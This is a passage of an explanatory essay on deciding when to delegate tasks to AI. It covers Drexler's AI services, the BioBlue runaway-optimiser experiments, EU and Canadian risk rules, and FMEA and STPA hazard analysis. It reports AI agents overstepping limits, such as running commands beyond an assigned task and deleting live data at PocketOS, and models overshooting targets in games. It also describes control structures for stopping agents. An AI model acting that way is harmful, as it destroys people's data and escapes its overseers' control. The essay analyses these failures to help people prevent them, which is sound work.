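Large projects are harder to fit into this scheme. Drexler proposed dividing them up, as engineering firms already do. To design a machine, one service would discuss the client's wishes, another would turn them into a specification, and others would generate and test designs. He also thought people would keep making the big strategic decisions, since these are less urgent than tactical ones and leave time to weigh an AI system's advice.

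The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly and gave his own essay as an example, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing most of it. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. He also argued that many services would need similar abilities, so combining them in one system that could pick up new tasks quickly would be more efficient.

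Ngo expected competition to remove people as well. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying one. It may then merge its narrow systems into one and give that system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value".

According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. In his report, Drexler similarly warns that a system with internet access and the goal of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He and Ngo disagreed mainly about how strong the demand for these systems would be.

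Events since 2019 support Ngo's view of the technology, because a single language model can now translate, write code and run a shop. The evidence about goals is less clear. Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent an open-ended aim but kept people in charge of payments. Most of the jobs in earlier tests of AI agents, such as deleting an old branch of code, would have suited one of Drexler's services.

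### Do language models behave like the broomstick?

Drexler also pointed out that expected-utility maximisers began as an idealised model of human decision-makers, and that intelligent systems don't have to work that way. Language models learn to predict text, so the broomstick may be the wrong comparison. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models played four simple games, with ten runs of 100 turns each. On every turn, a model saw the full history, including its rewards, and answered with one or two numbers.

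- **One target:** The model chose how much to eat to keep a level in a simulated body near its target, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Both models mostly succeeded.
- **Two targets:** The model did the same for two independent levels. Both models drove one level far above its target in some runs.
- **Two stocks:** The model divided up to ten units a turn between two stocks, and each extra unit was worth less as a stock grew. Both models tended to put everything into one stock.
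- **A crop that regrows:** The more the model left in the ground, the more grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, and GPT-4o mini took too little.

The failures often came after a good start. In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels for about 40 turns, then kept adding to one that was already high enough. It finished 227 above a target of 100. In another run, it usually added five more than the time before and ended almost 11,000 above the target. By the game's formula, its choice on turn 99 earned 325 points for eating and a penalty of about 110,000 for the excess.

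In one run with the two stocks, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same stock from turn 11 to the end. That harvest was worth about 254 points. Keeping the stocks even would have earned about 337 and avoided the penalties for imbalance. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta separately report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that telling the models to balance the stocks helped a good deal, but some runs still failed.

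Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models resemble runaway optimisers, and their behaviour does look similar. In the cauldron argument, however, the broomstick keeps pouring because every bucket raises its expected score. GPT-4o mini kept eating while its score collapsed, which a competent maximiser of that score would never do. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can run past a stopping point, but it doesn't support the cauldron argument's explanation of why.

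One of the researchers' own explanations, which they call *self-imitation*, seems more likely. A model that has just answered 15, 20, 25 and 30 may answer 35 because that continues the sequence. This resembles the way models made more errors when their earlier answers contained errors. The researchers also suggest that training with rewards may have given the models a habit of maximising, or taught them to let success at one aim make up for neglect of another. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

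The right remedy depends on the cause. A satisficing rule would stop the broomstick, but GPT-4o mini already had a target and drifted away from it despite a penalty for exceeding it. A program that rejected any amount above ten would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

The researchers published selected examples and no overall rates, so it is hard to tell how common these failures are. The game also gave points for eating, which is odd when the aim is to stay near a target. This can't fully explain the failures, because the game with one target also gave points for eating and the models coped. Newer models that reason before each answer might do better, but the study didn't include any.

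Pihlakas and colleagues also quote the summary of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), a slot-machine experiment by Lee, Shin and colleagues. Language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. This may be due as much to the size of the bets as to letting the models decide when they had won enough, because a model that can place bigger bets can also lose its money faster.

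## How laws sort tasks by risk

Some governments have rules about how much checking an automated task needs before anyone delegates it. The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as *high-risk* but exempts systems that do only a narrow part of the work. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire. Singapore advises organisations to limit an AI agent's powers before they start using it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the EU and Canadian rules because it used an exact calculation and still produced false debts on a huge scale.

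### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product such as machinery or a medical device, or is itself the product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), this would include software that times a lift's doors. Most smart-home appliances fall outside this category because their failure causes only discomfort or higher bills. The distinction isn't always clear, since a heating failure like Nest's is uncomfortable for most households but dangerous for a baby.

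The second covers listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and public benefits. The text of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists, for example, AI that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits.

A high-risk system's *provider*, usually its developer, must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, declare that it complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. The *deployer*, the organisation using it, must inform the people affected and assign competent staff to oversee it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an employer who builds an AI agent to sift CVs can become a provider too.

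These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and to 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months. It also added that AI used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It didn't change the exemption for narrow tasks.

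### Four ways out

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, and from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

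- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** The recital mentions sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The guidelines add a program that files visa documents into fixed folders. If it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", it would lose the exemption.
- **It improves the result of finished human work.** Polishing a text that someone has already written qualifies, and so does pointing out contradictions in it. Producing a substantially different answer doesn't.
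- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A program may look for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, but it must not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** Indexing and searching files are examples. A program may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but if it recommends what to do about a particular claim, it is no longer just preparing.

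Small differences in a chatbot's task can change its legal risk category. A chatbot is exempt if it tells an officer an applicant's age, but high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's claim.

No system is exempt if it *profiles* people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The European Commission describes a program that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones. The program might meet the third condition, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

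A provider who claims the exemption has to document the reasons before selling the system or putting it into service. The document should describe the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets, and why it doesn't involve profiling. The provider must also register the system and show the document to the authorities on request.

The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company's blog, reported in July that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding law either.

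### Letting providers judge their own systems

The most obvious objection to the exemption is that a company decides for itself whether it qualifies, and it saves money by claiming that it does. The authorities can check the decision later, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before people start using the system.

A second objection is that the conditions treat a narrow task as a reason to expect little harm, although a mistake in a narrow task can still affect thousands of people. The European Commission states that a provider who meets one of the conditions doesn't have to assess the risk separately, even though some risk may remain.

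For example, the draft exempts AI that translates benefit applications, on the grounds that the translation isn't decisive. Suppose an office receives 100,000 translated applications a year, and the program mistranslates a phrase that appears in one of every 50, so 2,000 applications contain the same mistake. If the phrase says when someone stopped working, the mistake could easily decide the claim.

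The draft also exempts a program that summarises medical reports, provided the officer reviews the relevant information before deciding. That condition depends on the officer reading reports that the summary was meant to save them from reading, and people with an automated aid often check less carefully, as the students in the flight-simulator experiment did. The Commission recognises part of this problem, since it doesn't let a provider avoid the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement.

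There is also a good case for the exemption. Without it, a program that finds duplicate forms would need the same risk assessment and documentation as one that refuses benefits. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that classifying a system too high brings unnecessary costs and slows innovation. An office might keep doing the work by hand instead, with the mistakes that clerks make.

The exemption also has safeguards. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the duties. The Commission must remove one of the exemption's conditions if there is reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

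The defenders' case is strongest where an officer can easily compare the output with the original. If a program marks two forms as duplicates, for example, the officer can look at both. But an officer who can't read Arabic can't check a translation from Arabic this way, however narrow the task is.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments whose systems make or support *administrative decisions*, which are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI, even if an officer makes the final decision.

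Before using such a system, a department has to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
2. It answers 41 questions about precautions, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it scores at least 80% for precautions, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from its risk score.
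4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.

A system with 90 of 169 points for risk, or 53%, would be at Level III. If it had 62 points for precautions, its risk score would drop to 76.5, or 45%, and it would move down to Level II, but with 61 points it would stay at Level III.

Each level has its own duties. The table follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

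| Level | Likely effects | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | Can be automated | None |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | At least one | Can be automated | None |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

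A department can also meet the expert requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, it must consult its lawyers from the start, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. A revision in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

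The scoring doesn't always match the descriptions in the table. Questions about a system's effects, including how long they last and whether they are reversible, are worth at most 52 points, while questions about its data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum for its effects and for the type of decision (8 points), but nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points. That is only 36%, which would put it at Level II however permanent the harm. A real system would score some points in the other sections, but reversibility carries little weight on its own.

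The tool's treatment of missing information is harder to defend. Under its instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that doesn't know whether people can recover from a wrong decision may therefore get a lower risk score than one that knows they can't. The department has to repeat the assessment before launch, but this helps only if someone has looked for the answer in the meantime.

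*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission by the AI governance group AIGS Canada, calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory *safety cases*, in which a department would have to argue from evidence that its system is safe. The group compares these safeguards with those in aviation and nuclear power. Such safeguards would suit advanced AI in high-stakes decisions but would be excessive for many Level I systems.

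### Income averaging under both sets of rules

If a European government used AI to claim debts calculated from averaged income, it would be reclaiming benefits, which is a listed use. The government couldn't argue that the system merely prepares for a decision, because the system would produce a debt for a particular person. This might also count as profiling, since the system would evaluate that person's economic situation.

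The European Commission treats connected modules as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. Splitting the program up therefore wouldn't help a department, even if one module only converted annual figures into fortnightly ones, which sounds like a narrow procedural task.

However, the AI Act would probably not cover Robodebt. To count as AI, a system has to infer from its input how to produce its output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. A program that divides by 26 because a programmer wrote that rule doesn't infer anything, and another recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed formula would give the woman in the earlier example the same false bill for A$2,275 as a trained model that had learned to spread income evenly. Only the model would be high-risk under the Act, although European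 data-protection law would apply to both.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that "automate calculations" or apply straightforward criteria set out in law. This leaves a gap, because a department could describe averaging as a calculation and skip the directive's assessment.

That would be a poor reading of the guide. Robodebt replaced the compliance officer's judgement about whether a debt existed, and the guide covers systems that replace judgement, however simple they are. Australian law also didn't set out averaging as the method. But a department that is wrong about the law could make the same mistake about the directive.

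| System | EU AI Act | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula averages income and issues a debt | Probably missed, because it isn't AI | Covered, unless the department treats it as a mere calculation |
| A trained model estimates fortnightly income and issues a debt | High-risk | Covered |
| AI finds suspicious claims for an officer to investigate | High-risk | Covered |

The last row resembles the practice before Robodebt. The EU Act would put it in the same class as the trained model that issues debts automatically, though it would be much less dangerous. Canada's directive could give the two different levels.

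The level would matter a great deal, because only Levels III and IV require a person to make the final decision. Departments don't always rate changes to benefits highly. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put a tool for recalculating Employment Insurance at Level I, with 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, though the tool may have deserved that rating. Officials planning a scheme like Robodebt might call its effects reversible because the government can refund a debt, but a refund doesn't undo years of anxiety or bring back someone who has died. The EU Act is stricter on this point. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it can't count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

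The directive also has limits unrelated to risk. It doesn't cover systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them, and it doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and pays child benefit.

Even a law that fully covered Robodebt might not have stopped it. Canada's requirement to consult lawyers would have added little, since officials already had legal advice against income averaging. Publishing the assessment and having an outside expert review the formula would probably have done more.

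### Limiting an agent beforehand

An AI agent can do serious damage while performing a task that isn't on the EU's list. Neither the EU's rules nor Canada's directive would have applied to the agent at PocketOS, because routine work on a company's test system isn't a listed use and the directive covers only federal departments.

When an agent has a listed use, the European Commission intends to assess its linked actions together, so that a provider can't exempt them one at a time. One passage in its draft applies this rule only if the actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose, but another seems to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. The final version needs to resolve this inconsistency, because a harmless tool for finding duplicates could be part of a much larger agent.

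Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for AI agents deals more directly with reach. It calls for deployers to limit an agent's powers before deployment, for example by restricting the tools and data it can use. This advice applies equally to a car-rental database and a benefits office, and deployers can follow it without predicting which mistake the agent will make.

But a deployer can limit only the powers it knows about, and PocketOS's founder said he didn't know everything the company's token could do.

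## Methods for assessing a task before delegating it

Before the agent started work, PocketOS could have checked what its token could do. Engineers have had systematic methods for this sort of check since about 1950. They developed these methods for aircraft, factories and cars, where a team can usually list the parts and steps of a job in advance. Making that list is much harder when an AI agent chooses the steps itself.

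### Dividing a job between people and machines

In a 1951 report on American air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once.

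Designers can use the list for function allocation, which means breaking a job into functions and giving each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it better. For benefit debts, this leads to roughly the arrangement Australia had before Robodebt, in which a computer compared the income figures and an officer judged whether the person owed anything.

Fitts's list is a poor guide to delegating tasks to AI agents, partly because they can now recognise patterns and improvise, which the list treats as human strengths. It also compares only how well humans and machines do the work, and does not cover how many people a single mistake could affect.

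*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats automation as a scale rather than an all-or-nothing choice. It divides a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it acts on its own with no human involvement. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it.

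Designers first consider how a given level of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens favoured lower levels of automation for choosing risky actions, unless a person couldn't respond in time. A later meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports this advice.

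The scale is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may go through all four stages hundreds of times in one task. A command it runs to gather information can also change something. Yan's experiment with approvals suggests that Level 5 may protect people less than it appears to.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to dividing work using lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (the "MABA-MABA" of the title). They argued that designers can't replace a person with a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged, because automation creates new work and makes people adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines would work together, including whether people could see what the machine was doing and redirect it.

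Robodebt illustrates Dekker and Woods's point, because automating the debts also ended the conversations between officers and recipients. But their question doesn't tell a designer which functions to automate, so it can't fully replace the older methods.

Bara (2026) tries to combine the two ideas in *HAIF*, which proposes levels of autonomy for teams that use AI and criteria for moving a task up or down. Bara also describes the kind of change that Dekker and Woods had in mind. An AI system can write a 20-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours and needs the same skilled people whose workload the system was supposed to reduce. Bara leaves testing the scheme in real teams to future work.

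### Scoring the ways a part can fail

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, began as an American military procedure in 1949, and carmakers later adopted it widely. A team lists the parts of a machine or the steps of a process, and then the ways in which each could fail. It scores every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- **Severity:** how bad the effect would be.
- **Occurrence:** how often the failure is likely to happen.
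- **Detection:** how likely it is to go unnoticed, with 10 for a failure that almost nobody would catch in time.

The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first. A washing machine might have these two entries:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drum turns with the door open | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
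| The filter leaves fluff on dark clothes | 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

The products are equal, although a sensible manufacturer would fix the drum first. Multiplication gives odd results here because the scores are ranks, not quantities. On one scale from the car industry, an occurrence score of 10 means about one failure in ten and a score of 2 means about one in a million, so a fivefold difference in score represents a 100,000-fold difference in frequency. Severity scores have the same problem, because a score five times as high does not mean that losing an arm is five times as bad as fluff.

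In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a table that sorts failures into high, medium and low priority and gives severity the most weight. The table resolves ties like this one, but it doesn't help with a danger the team never listed.

FMEA might have caught the problem at Knight Capital. A team going through the installation step by step could easily have written down "technician misses a server" and noticed that nobody would detect it. Robodebt's error would have been harder to catch, because the program was supposed to divide a year's income by 26. A team would have listed a false debt as a failure only if somebody already doubted that rule.

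In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for an AI coding agent. They decided against it because it suits failures of individual parts, and they expected many of the dangers to come from how the parts interact.

An open-ended task also makes the occurrence score mostly guesswork. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies reported incidents with coding agents, and 134 of them, or 24.5%, involved destructive operations. But without the total number of tasks the agents completed, this percentage can't be converted into a rate per task. A team that guesses 4 instead of 2 for occurrence doubles the final number.

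### Looking for unsafe commands

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the engineer Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind it. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, so they study the commands that people and machines give each other and the information they receive back. Carlucci and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system, or *hazards*, could lead to them.
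2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what commands each part and what information comes back.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*. A command can cause a hazard if nobody gives it when it is needed, if somebody gives it when it is dangerous, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct command could still go wrong on its way or have an unexpected effect.

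The third step can expose a fault even when a program works as its designers intended. In Robodebt, for example, sending a debt notice is unsafe if the person owes nothing. An analyst would then look at what information the program has about whether the person owes anything, and would find an annual income figure but no fortnightly one.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that AI needs this kind of analysis because older methods work best when accidents come from broken parts and the system doesn't learn or adapt. An AI system can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still create a hazard. Their framework, a set of prompts for finding the causes, covers a simple arrangement of one controller and one process, and they haven't yet extended it to groups of agents or self-modifying systems.

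Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents. The company's safety team and its engineers can both stop the agent. The engineers also give it tasks and set its permissions, and the agent writes code and runs *shell commands*, typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The researchers' list of unsafe control actions includes an engineer leaving the agent with more permissions than its task requires, the safety team stopping the agent too late, and the agent running commands "that exceed scope of assigned task".

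Several of the identified causes would apply to PocketOS or something similar. The agent may interpret the task more broadly than the engineer intended. An engineer may revoke a permission while the agent still has a stored token that works. Someone may stop the agent correctly, but only after other programs have picked up its output.

The researchers also used the *functional resonance analysis method* to study how safeguards weaken during ordinary work. For example, exceptions to the permission rules may accumulate while the agent produces more and more code and the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change looks reasonable on its own, so analysts who study only the intended control structure may miss the combined effect.

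Carlucci and colleagues didn't have the operating data to confirm that any of this happens in a real company, and they chose not to rank the hazards. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by turning its results into rules that a computer can enforce. The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. The tools all work properly, but when a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

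The researchers derived two rules from this hazard. An email may not contain details that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. A program outside the agent would check each use of a tool and block it, require it, allow it or refer it to the user.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, using software to search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This supports the design's logic, but the researchers hadn't yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules also depend on someone labelling private information correctly.

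It is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything, which is a reason to choose one with a narrow job. Restricting the job is much like limiting a driverless taxi to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive.

STPA takes a lot of work even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with 5 components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in four ways and each of those has four possible causes, the analysts have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to consider.

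Researchers have therefore started to use language models for some of the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that the models were effective at working through a checklist of unsafe actions. Carlucci and colleagues had one model generate about 250 scenarios and another group them into a few dozen types, but warn that this can skew which scenarios the analysts consider.

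A company that delegates its safety analysis to a language model needs to assess that task too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such a tool. The hazards included unlogged model calls and a report that the tool emailed with unresolved errors.

### Rating the task itself

Scoring the task as a whole is quicker than analysing every command. Nobody seems to have checked, for any of the four schemes below, whether the tasks it rates as suitable for delegation go better than the rest.

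Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eleven characteristics of a task. Besides reversibility, verifiability, complexity, uncertainty and subjectivity, they include how much failure would matter, how long the task takes, what it costs, what limits apply, and what resources and how much background information it needs. The need for background information affects privacy, because an agent that needs to know more about someone can reveal more.

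The framework also distinguishes carrying out a narrow task to a strict specification from open-ended delegation, in which the agent may set its own subgoals. Short, predictable tasks of little importance could go without the full assessment, since it might take more effort than the task is worth. The framework is a proposal, and although its checklist is sensible, the definitions don't include a scale or a way to weigh one characteristic against another.

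Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, surveyed people about which tasks they would want to delegate to AI. The survey covered four factors: the person's motivation for doing the task, its difficulty, its risk, and how far they would trust a machine with it. Participants seldom wanted full automation, but they valued help from AI. The survey was the first of its kind, but it measured preferences, and people may trust a machine that doesn't deserve it. It also predates AI agents, so the answers could be different now.

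Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate 18,796 tasks from an American database of occupations. The models chose one of four levels:

| Level | What an agent can do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing substantial | 25.9% |
| 1 | Help at each step while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| 2 | Complete large parts, with a person doing or checking the rest | 47.6% |
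| 3 | Complete the whole task, given only the goal and access | 2.4% |

The researchers estimate that agents could at least partly take over tasks that make up 35.2% of the task time in world employment, and fully take over tasks that make up 2.5%. According to the models' ratings, full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Longer tasks tend to contain at least one step that needs a human.

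The ratings depend a good deal on which model does the rating and how it is instructed. Used alone, one model would have put the world figure at 35.3% and the other at 51.4%. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, the first model rated 37.6% at level 2 or above under neutral instructions, but 56.8% when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño did check the ratings in other ways. A group led by Jiménez Londoño rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and chose the same level for 71% of them. Across 101 countries, the index correlated closely (0.86) with how much people used Anthropic's Claude. But people can often use an agent for work it does badly, and the ratings themselves came from Claude models.

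The index measures whether an agent could do the work, not whether a mistake would be serious. Every payroll clerk task in the ratings reached at least level 2, although one wrong formula could underpay a whole workforce. The researchers also record a lack of access as a barrier to delegation, though at PocketOS it would have saved the database.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, deal more directly with the decision to delegate. Their protocol, developed at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, takes each role through five tests, or "gates", in order:

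1. Would automation save at least 15%? If not, a person keeps the role.
2. Would the organisation lose knowledge that nobody has written down? If the risk score is 0.70 or more, a person keeps the role.
3. Would it become less able to recover from a failure? The same limit and result apply.
4. Might regulators require human oversight? At 0.70 or more, AI does the work and a person supervises.
5. Would customers or staff lose trust? At 0.70 or more, a person decides and AI only helps.

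A role that passes all five tests still needs a person to supervise it if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or higher. A role with four moderately high risks, such as 0.65 on each, would therefore need supervision. In the paper's invented examples, the bank would automate invoice entry but keep people for sorting urgent incidents, which scores 0.82 on the third test.

Each risk score is a weighted average of three components, so it can hide a serious weakness. For resilience, the difficulty of recovery and the handling of new threats each count for 0.35, and the number of dependent automated systems counts for 0.30. A role with the worst possible scores for recovery and dependent systems, and a zero for new threats, gets 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 and passes the gate. The total score in Canada's questionnaire can similarly hide permanent effects.

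Rodríguez Arias and colleagues took the weights and limits from discussions among the laboratory's experts. They are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions whose outcomes they can observe, but have no results yet. They also have not measured whether two analysts would score the same role alike. The calculation always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but that is of little help if one analyst scores "requires expert judgement" as 2 and another scores it as 4.

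### Three tasks side by side

The ratings can differ greatly between a wash cycle, a run of automated debt letters and an AI agent told to "clean up unused storage". In this example, the debt letters are based on income averaging, and the agent works for a company that keeps its test and live systems in one cloud account.

| | Wash cycle | Debt letters | "Clean up unused storage" |
|---|---|---|---|
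| **Definition** | High: a fixed programme with a clear end | High: exact data, formula and amount | Low: no definition of "unused", and a free choice of means |
| **Reach** | One load, behind a locked door | The income and health of everyone in the records | Everything the agent's login can change |
| **Reversibility** | None for a shrunken jumper, but it is cheap to replace | Partial: refunds can't undo distress or a death | Depends on whether copies exist elsewhere |
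| **Verifiability** | High: look at the clothes | High for the arithmetic, low for the debt without payslips | High for the space freed, low for whether anyone needed the files |

The wash cycle and the run of debt letters are equally well defined, so a rating based on definition alone would treat them as similar risks. Nobody can judge the storage task's reach or reversibility without knowing how the company has set up the agent. "Unused" is also the kind of vague target that led agents to act on the wrong object in UnderSpecBench.

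The company can use an STPA of the storage task to find out what it should change. Suppose the agent has only three commands, for listing, copying and deleting volumes.

The main losses would be customers' records and the service that depends on them. The hazards are that the agent deletes a volume someone still needs, and that the company has no other copy. In the control structure, an engineer instructs the agent and can stop it, and the agent sends commands to the cloud provider. The agent receives the volumes' names and the dates programs last read them. The engineer receives only the agent's report.

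The command to delete a volume can then be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't delete a volume when it should | Old volumes use up the storage allowance, and the live system can't save new bookings |
| It deletes a volume when it shouldn't | The volume holds accounts that a program reads once a year |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It deletes a volume before it has finished copying it |
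| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It clears the test system and then moves on to another team's volumes |

The agent could delete the yearly accounts for several reasons. It may have accurate dates but treat any volume untouched for 90 days as unused. The dates may be misleading because someone moved the volume and reset its history. The agent may choose the right volume but send the identifier of a live one with the same name. Or the command may work but do more than anyone expected, as when Railway's deletion also removed the backups.

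Under the 90-day rule, the dates are correct, the agent applies the rule consistently and the cloud company carries out a valid command, so no part has failed. A team using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) might list a wrong date or a faulty command and still miss a problem that involves neither.

Each cause has a different remedy. The engineer could define "unused" or have the owners mark which volumes to delete. A login that can delete only test volumes would protect the live system from a wrong identifier, and copies stored elsewhere would survive the deletion of the originals. A 48-hour delay like Railway's would be too short to save the yearly accounts. Keeping a copy for 13 months would work, although the company would save less money on storage.

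The company could also let the agent propose deletions and have the owners approve them. That should work for a list of six clearly named volumes, but if the list has 400, the owners may approve all of it without reading it.

With three commands, each unsafe in four possible ways, the analysts have only 12 combinations to examine. An agent with a full command line could also compress files, shorten how long the company keeps backups or cancel a storage contract. Carlucci and colleagues had to treat all shell commands as a single control action. They correctly warn about commands beyond the scope of the task but don't identify them. Limiting the agent to the three commands makes the analysis manageable and removes some dangers the analysts might have missed.
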